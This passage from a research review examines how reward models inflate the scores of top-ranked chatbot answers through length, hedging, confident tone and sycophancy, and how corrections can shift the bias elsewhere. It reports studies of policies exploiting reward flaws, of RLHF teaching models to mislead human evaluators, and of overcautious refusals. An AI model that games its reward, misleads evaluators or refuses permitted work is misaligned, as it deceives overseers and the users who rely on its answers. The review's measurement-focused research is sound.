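The largest decline was on BIG-Bench Hard, which Gui and colleagues didn't test, and where the format of the answer may have decided the result. The two studies are therefore compatible. With a reasonably accurate reward model and a few dozen answers, the top-scoring answers are usually more accurate than the average answer, but they can get much worse with a weak reward model and hundreds of varied answers.

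### Clinical advice

Most chatbot requests have no single right answer that a program can check. For these, the best evidence comes from experts who rate an answer's quality separately from their preference for it.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such ratings from a platform where clinicians see two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians vote for the better answer and rate each one from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure. The full dataset has 26,804 votes from more than 736 clinicians on answers from 13 language models.

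The study shows what a reward model trained on such votes would learn, but it can't measure an upper tail directly because it doesn't involve a reward model. For 5,168 votes, the researchers could compare the preferred and rejected answers using the same clinician's ratings.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Same rating | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
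| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' data, when the clinician rated one answer as less harmful than the other, the vote went to that answer 93% of the time. When the clinician rated one as more accurate, it won 97% of the time. The paper emphasizes that 46.0% of the votes carried no positive signal about harmlessness and 39.0% carried none about accuracy, but in most of those cases the clinician had rated the two answers equally. The votes are therefore a much better guide to safety than the paper's title suggests, although a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it too generously.

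In 19.8% of the votes, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria, so something else must have decided those votes. To find out what, the researchers fitted regressions that predict the vote from different groups of features. Their measure of fit is 0 for a model with no useful information and approaches 1 for perfect prediction.

| Features in the regression | Fit |
|---|---|
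| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does, but the two groups overlap heavily. Adding length, clarity and completeness to a regression that already includes accuracy and harmlessness improves the fit by about 0.18. Adding accuracy and harmlessness to one that already includes the other three improves it by about 0.14. Clarity and completeness also have real value in medical advice, since a patient who gets a complete list of warning signs is better off than one who gets half of it. Only the part of the 0.18 that comes from length or from a false impression of completeness would inflate scores, and the regression can't isolate that part.

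The answers clinicians preferred were longer on average, but about half of the longer answers failed on accuracy, compared with 24% of the shorter ones. Among the shorter answers, models that clinicians preferred also tended to have higher accuracy ratings, with a correlation of 0.62. Among the longer answers, the correlation was 0.01. Harder questions could explain some of this, since they had higher failure rates and may get longer answers. Still, we would expect this pattern if length made it harder for clinicians to notice mistakes.

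Comparisons between whole models are less informative because the models answered different questions. Some had to interpret heart recordings, where failures were very common, so a model could have a high failure rate because its cases were hard. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 7.2%. Across the 12 models in the main table, the correlation between preference and this failure rate is about −0.06. A chart in the paper gives −0.61, but the table doesn't reproduce that figure.

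The ties may be the most important result for the upper tail. A policy's highest-scoring answers to one prompt are probably more alike in safety than answers from 13 different models. If so, ties will be more common among them, and length or presentation will determine the outcome of more comparisons.

### When raters miss the errors at the top

The accuracy of the ratings in such studies depends on how well raters spot mistakes, and training against a reward model can make mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often human evaluators misjudged an answer's correctness before and after the policy's training.

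| Task and reward | Evaluators wrong before RLHF | Evaluators wrong after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward for that task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

If evaluators only have to judge answers right or wrong, guessing would give a 50% error rate, so the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. They approved substantially more wrong answers after the policy was trained, and in question answering they were often completely confident in those approvals. The policy had become more convincing without getting better at the task.

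Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, so a trained policy's ordinary answers resemble the upper tail of the starting policy's answers. The evaluators' mistakes are therefore indirect evidence about that tail. In a further test, policies trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible for the mistakes.

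This makes it risky to estimate the wrong share of the upper tail by asking people. Let w be the true wrong share, f the chance that a rater approves a wrong answer, and g the chance that a rater rejects a correct one. The share of answers that raters mark as wrong is then

w(1 − f) + (1 − w)g

Suppose 40% of the top answers are wrong and raters reject 10% of the correct ones. If they approve 30% of the wrong answers, they will report that 34% of the top answers are wrong. If they approve 60%, they will report only 22%. The upper tail would seem to have improved, but only because the raters missed more of its errors. The crowdworkers who checked assertive answers for Hosking and colleagues also missed more errors.

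### How to count inflated answers

None of these studies measures how many of the highest-scoring answers to open-ended prompts are inflated. The closest result is the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, but its replies came from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The studies of verifiable tasks measure the share of answers that are wrong or the excess in the upper tail, and the clinical study measures votes.

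An experiment could measure the inflated share directly. For length, it might work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 answers from one policy to each of 200 open-ended prompts, score them, and record the top ten for each prompt.
2. Rewrite all the answers to a similar length without changing their content, and score them again.
3. Have experts compare a sample of original and rewritten answers, with enough time and reference material to check the facts. This shows how much of the change in score the extra length deserved, and that part goes back into the new scores.
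4. Rank the answers again and count how many of the original top ten have dropped out.

Rewriting only the top ten answers would exaggerate how much of the upper tail is inflated. If length adds half a point to every answer, it changes no ranks, but removing that half point from only the top ten could push all ten out of the upper tail.

Lucky answers are a bigger problem. Any rewrite is likely to remove the random error that put them at the top, so these answers would drop out even if length had no effect on the score. The experiment therefore needs a control group, in which the rewriting model changes the length of each answer and then changes it back, as in the double rewrites of Reber and colleagues. If 45% of the top answers drop out when their length is neutralized and 30% drop out in the control group, the inflated share is roughly 15%.

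With 200 prompts, there would be 2,000 answers in the upper tail. If 20% of them dropped out, the standard error would be about 1 point if answers dropped out independently, and about 3 points if all ten answers to a prompt always stayed or left together. Even having three experts check every answer in the upper tail would take 6,000 comparisons, less than a quarter of the number of votes in the clinical dataset.

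Much of this would be easier in mathematics, because a program can check that a rewritten solution still has the same final answer. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, so the top 1% would contain about 1,280 answers. The grading program would have to accept correct answers in any format, or it would mark some wrong only because the final answer wasn't in a box.

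## What happens to the top scores when one feature is corrected

If a reward model stops giving credit for length, the answers that ranked highest because of their length should drop, and better ones should replace them. In the constructed pool of 10,000 answers, removing the 1.5-point feature raised the share of excellent answers in the top 109 from 29% to 53%. That correction was ideal because it removed exactly the unearned credit and left no other spurious feature. Real corrections have to estimate the unearned credit, and they leave the reward model's other biases in place. Comparing the top answers before and after a correction therefore also provides some evidence of what else had raised their scores.

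### Two ways to remove credit for length

The simpler method works on the scores alone. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the score that an answer of a given length usually gets and subtract it:

1. Score many answers to many prompts and record their lengths.
2. Fit a smooth curve of score against length. To find its height at 200 words, for example, fit a line to the answers closest to 200 words, with the most weight on the nearest ones. Repeat the fit with less weight on outliers.
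3. Subtract the height of the curve at an answer's length from that answer's score.

In symbols, with γ for the strength of the correction (usually 1):

corrected score = score − γ × typical score at that length

This needs no retraining, but it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it also removes any credit that longer answers deserve.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption. Their reward model scores quality and length separately and learns from the prompt how much the length score should count, so a long answer can keep credit for its length when the prompt requests a detailed guide but lose it when the prompt is a yes-or-no question. According to Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and an ordinary policy's in 28%, although the new answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). This was a single training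 run. A policy trained with a cruder correction, which balanced the training data by length, won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the policy before reinforcement learning.

Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model's internal state, using the same projection they used for hedging and agreement. They sample 64 answers to each of 293 open-ended prompts and find the length direction by comparing the two longest answers to each prompt with the two shortest. Each prompt contributes equally to both groups, so differences between prompts cancel. The direction may still include other information that tends to accompany length, which the projection also removes.

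On prepared pairs, the method worked as intended. When the correct mathematics solution was verbose, the share of pairs in which AllenAI-Llama-8B scored it above the incorrect one rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the model's accuracy with concise solutions hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that its apparent skill there came from length. Removing the hedging direction worked even better. Afterwards, the five reward models were, on average, almost as accurate when the correct answer was hedged as when it was not.

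### Whether better answers move up

To see which answers reach the top of a large pool, which prepared pairs don't show, the researchers applied both length corrections to best-of-64 selection, using answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Lamparth et al. and Fein et al. both report this experiment, and the two papers share their lead researchers, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

The length-adjusted win rates below compare the answers each reward model selected after the correction with those it selected before. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

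| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation with length, before | After calibration | After activation removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, activation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
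| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

The calibration succeeded by its own standard, reducing the average absolute correlation between length and score across all pooled AlpacaEval answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 only compares answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the correlation became stronger for three of the four newer models, and all four now favored shorter answers.

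A curve fitted across prompts can easily cause this. Suppose that 100 extra words add 0.2 points among answers to the same prompt, and that hard questions get answers 300 words longer than easy ones, with scores 3 points higher. The fitted curve then rises by about 1 point per 100 words. After it is subtracted, 100 extra words lower an answer's score by about 0.8 points relative to other answers to the same prompt. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the calibration instead left all five models favoring longer answers. We would expect that if harder problems get longer solutions with lower scores.

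Mathematics also shows directly whether the answers that move up are correct.

| Reward model | Best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K, before | After calibration | After activation removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
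| Average | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Activation removal is the best evidence here that correcting one feature can improve the top answers. It raised the length-controlled win rate on four of the five models and increased average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 62.8%. But nearly all of the accuracy gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models averaged about 69.4% before and after, which makes sense because their scores on these answers already had almost no correlation with length.

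A rough comparison suggests that length caused only a small share of DeBERTa's errors. Given the same 64 answers per question, Skywork-Qwen-8B chose a correct one on 71.9% of the questions, 39.1 points more than DeBERTa. So on at least 39.1% of the questions, DeBERTa ranked a wrong answer first although a correct one was available. Removing the length direction cut its within-prompt correlation with length from 0.297 to almost zero but recovered only 3.6 of those 39.1 points, leaving over 90% of the avoidable errors. Other spurious features may explain some of these, but DeBERTa barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so many of the wrong answers probably ranked first by chance.

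Removing the length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B's activations moved the correlation between its scores and length closer to zero, but the answers it selected got worse, with a win rate of 46.2%. The direction probably contained something useful besides length.

Huang and colleagues also reported better results than this re-test suggests. Calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models, and policies trained with the calibrated scores gained about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate. Lamparth and colleagues kept γ at 1 without tuning it for each reward model. So calibration can help, but a developer can't tell from a low pooled correlation whether it has.

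### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Correction can have larger side effects when a policy trains on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and a simple charge for length:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With λ at 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ, then tested them on questions outside the training data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short written answers, each policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

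| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

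The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and was wrong more often. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the change. Confidence also became a less reliable sign of correctness, as the chance that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

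Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one feature makes training exploit another. In their explanation, the reward model already penalizes hedging, and because hedges add words, a length penalty pushes the policy further toward dropping them.

Leaving out "I'm not sure" could explain the policy's higher confidence, but it doesn't make correct answers wrong, so it doesn't explain most of the growth in the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. That gap grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase. The policy may have worked through questions less carefully, or it may have declined to answer more often, which the researchers didn't measure. They also didn't check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident answers, which must be true for their explanation to hold.

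The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, and the drop at λ = 4 could be due to chance. All the runs used the same starting policy, reward model and set of prompts.

Other models may respond differently. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other policies with a length penalty and a different reward model. Win rates still declined late in training, but the visible problem was overcautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence. They described these refusals from examples and didn't measure whether the penalty had made them more common.

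### Why a fixed test set can miss a displaced bias

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. This test can show that the score no longer depends on length. But how training changes confident tone or true quality depends on how each correlates with length in the policy's own answers.

A small example with invented numbers makes the reason visible. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations, and that length and confidence are spurious. If all three follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers and β is 1, the ideal KL-penalised policy shifts the average of each one by

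its covariance with quality + its covariance with length + its covariance with confidence

Removing length from the score removes the middle term, so average true quality and average confidence each change by the negative of their own covariance with length. The next table shows the effect of this correction on the same reward model with four starting policies. Each stated relation is a covariance of 0.3 or −0.3.

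| Longer answers from the starting policy tend to be | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | +0.3 | 0 | The correction succeeds |
| Worse and less confident | +0.3 | +0.3 | Quality rises, but so does another bias |
| Better and less confident | −0.3 | +0.3 | Another bias rises and quality falls |
| Better | −0.3 | 0 | The correction removes useful credit |

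A fixed test set gives identical results in all four cases, because neither its answers nor their scores depend on the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no measure computed on a fixed test set can always separate these outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. Testing for several biases at once doesn't help if the answers stay fixed.

The third row may describe their own experiment, if the policy's longer answers were both more accurate and more hedged. In that case, the credit for length had favored hedged answers, partly offsetting the bias toward confident tone among the highest-scoring answers.

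The proof shows that a fixed test can mislead, but not how often it does. Ranking accuracy on such tests is still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with success in best-of-N and 0.61 with success in reinforcement learning. The proof also doesn't apply when the test answers come from the starting policy itself, because the relevant covariances can then be measured. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by using a large pool of the policy's own answers, like those used for best-of-64, and recording true quality and several other features.

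Few do. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases:

- Twelve report that the trained or selected answers improved, without measuring enough other features to show whether a different bias had grown.
- Thirteen don't measure the effect on those answers, or don't separate it from other changes.
- Five show quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the calibration and activation removal, the evidence is the best-of-64 experiment above.

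None of the 30 works measured how confident the resulting answers sounded. Most of the works with relevant evidence report an improvement after correction, but we rarely know what replaced the bias that the correction removed.

### Shorter answers and endorsement

A length penalty should increase any feature that is more common in a policy's shorter answers, so those features are worth watching. Agreeing with the user may be one of them.

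Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight chatbots to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the chatbot and the post, answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the rest. Criticism may take more explaining than approval.

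This is a correlation in chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show that a length penalty would increase endorsement. When the same chatbots gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, siding with the author was not reliably linked to the length of the full answer. In the length-penalty experiment, there was also no clear change in how often the policy abandoned correct answers under pressure, though that is a different kind of sycophancy.

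However, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became worse on both. For such a policy, removing the reward for length might also reduce sycophancy.

### Scoring against explicit criteria

Instead of removing spurious features one at a time, a developer can list what should earn credit and ignore everything else. In *Chasing the Tail*, each prompt has its own rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights. One language model writes the rubric and another checks each answer against it:

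score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose answers to a medical question are graded on three criteria. Naming the correct diagnosis and recognizing an emergency each have a weight of 3, and mentioning the usual treatment has a weight of 1. An answer that omits only the treatment scores 6/7, or 0.86. Bullet points and a confident tone don't raise the score unless a criterion includes them.

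Many good answers meet every criterion in a short rubric and tie for first place, so Zhang and colleagues refine each rubric in rounds. In each round, they score a pool of answers from stronger models and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the top two. The difference becomes a new or sharper criterion. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

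To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with different rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. "Strong" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "weaker" ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The last column is the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

| How the rubric was made | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | HealthBench |
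|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of weaker answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of strong answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of strong answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

The gains came together with better judgement among good answers. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen model, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which was better 40.3% of the time, and those refined with several strong models agreed 47.9% of the time. On pairs from the untrained base policy, agreement rose less, from 66.2% to 69.8%. (Ties count as disagreements, so 50% isn't the chance level here.)

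GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so any bias it has would count as quality. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of refinement, and the HealthBench scores offer some protection against the problem. The results also don't compare rubrics with a conventional reward model in the same training setup. They show that detailed rubrics work better than crude ones, but not that rubrics reduce inflation.

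Rubrics also have spurious features. In longer training runs, policies trained with the original rubrics improved and then declined quickly, and the refined rubrics only delayed the decline. Refined criteria can also reward length again. Of the refinements to the health rubrics, 16.7% required explicit statements or justifications, which take extra words, and 2.1% required a particular structure or format.

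In a separate experiment described by Lamparth and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a rubric that gave 90.2% of its weight to criteria rewarding an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria. Judges who didn't see the rubric rated the trained policy higher than the original only on completeness, and lower on factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. The model checking the criteria also gave more undeserved credit as training went on, with stronger judges rejecting 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later.

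People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate such tricks. A method from October 2026 instead looks during training for flaws common among the higher-scored answers, and penalises them. It examines the policy's own answers as they change, which a fixed test set can't do. The method still needs a way to recognise the flaws, and a flaw common among high-scoring answers may not be the reason they score highly.

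### How many features share the top

Correcting one spurious feature would greatly improve the top-scoring answers if that feature caused most of the undeserved high scores, but should barely improve them if it is one of many small causes.

We can estimate the difference with a simple model. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the unearned part of the score has a variance of 3, and everything follows independent bell curves. The best of 64 answers then has an expected true quality of

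2.35 / √(1 + unearned variance)

standard deviations above average, which is about 1.18. The next table divides the unearned variance equally among several sources and removes one of them.

| Number of equal sources | Quality of the best of 64 after removing one | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.05 |

The small improvements from correcting length look more like the lower rows. Even DeBERTa, whose scores depended on length the most of the five models, still made over 90% of its avoidable errors on GSM8K after the correction. For the newer models, small gains are weaker evidence that many features inflate scores, because length already had so little influence on their scores. But Skywork-Llama-8B also penalizes hedging, accepts some wrong suggestions from users and gives credit for invented details, so several features can inflate its scores.

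Random error is also a source in this model, and correcting features doesn't remove it. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how many of the remaining sources are spurious features.

In the model, testing corrections one at a time also understates their value. With three equal sources, removing the first adds 0.18 to the quality of the best answer, the second adds 0.30, and the third adds 0.69. A correction that seems almost useless on its own could help much more once others are in place, provided the features don't offset each other, as length and confidence may have done in the training experiment. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, hedging, stated confidence and answer position together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.3% after). But they tested best-of-64 with only the length direction removed, so nobody has yet seen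 which answers score highest with all four removed.
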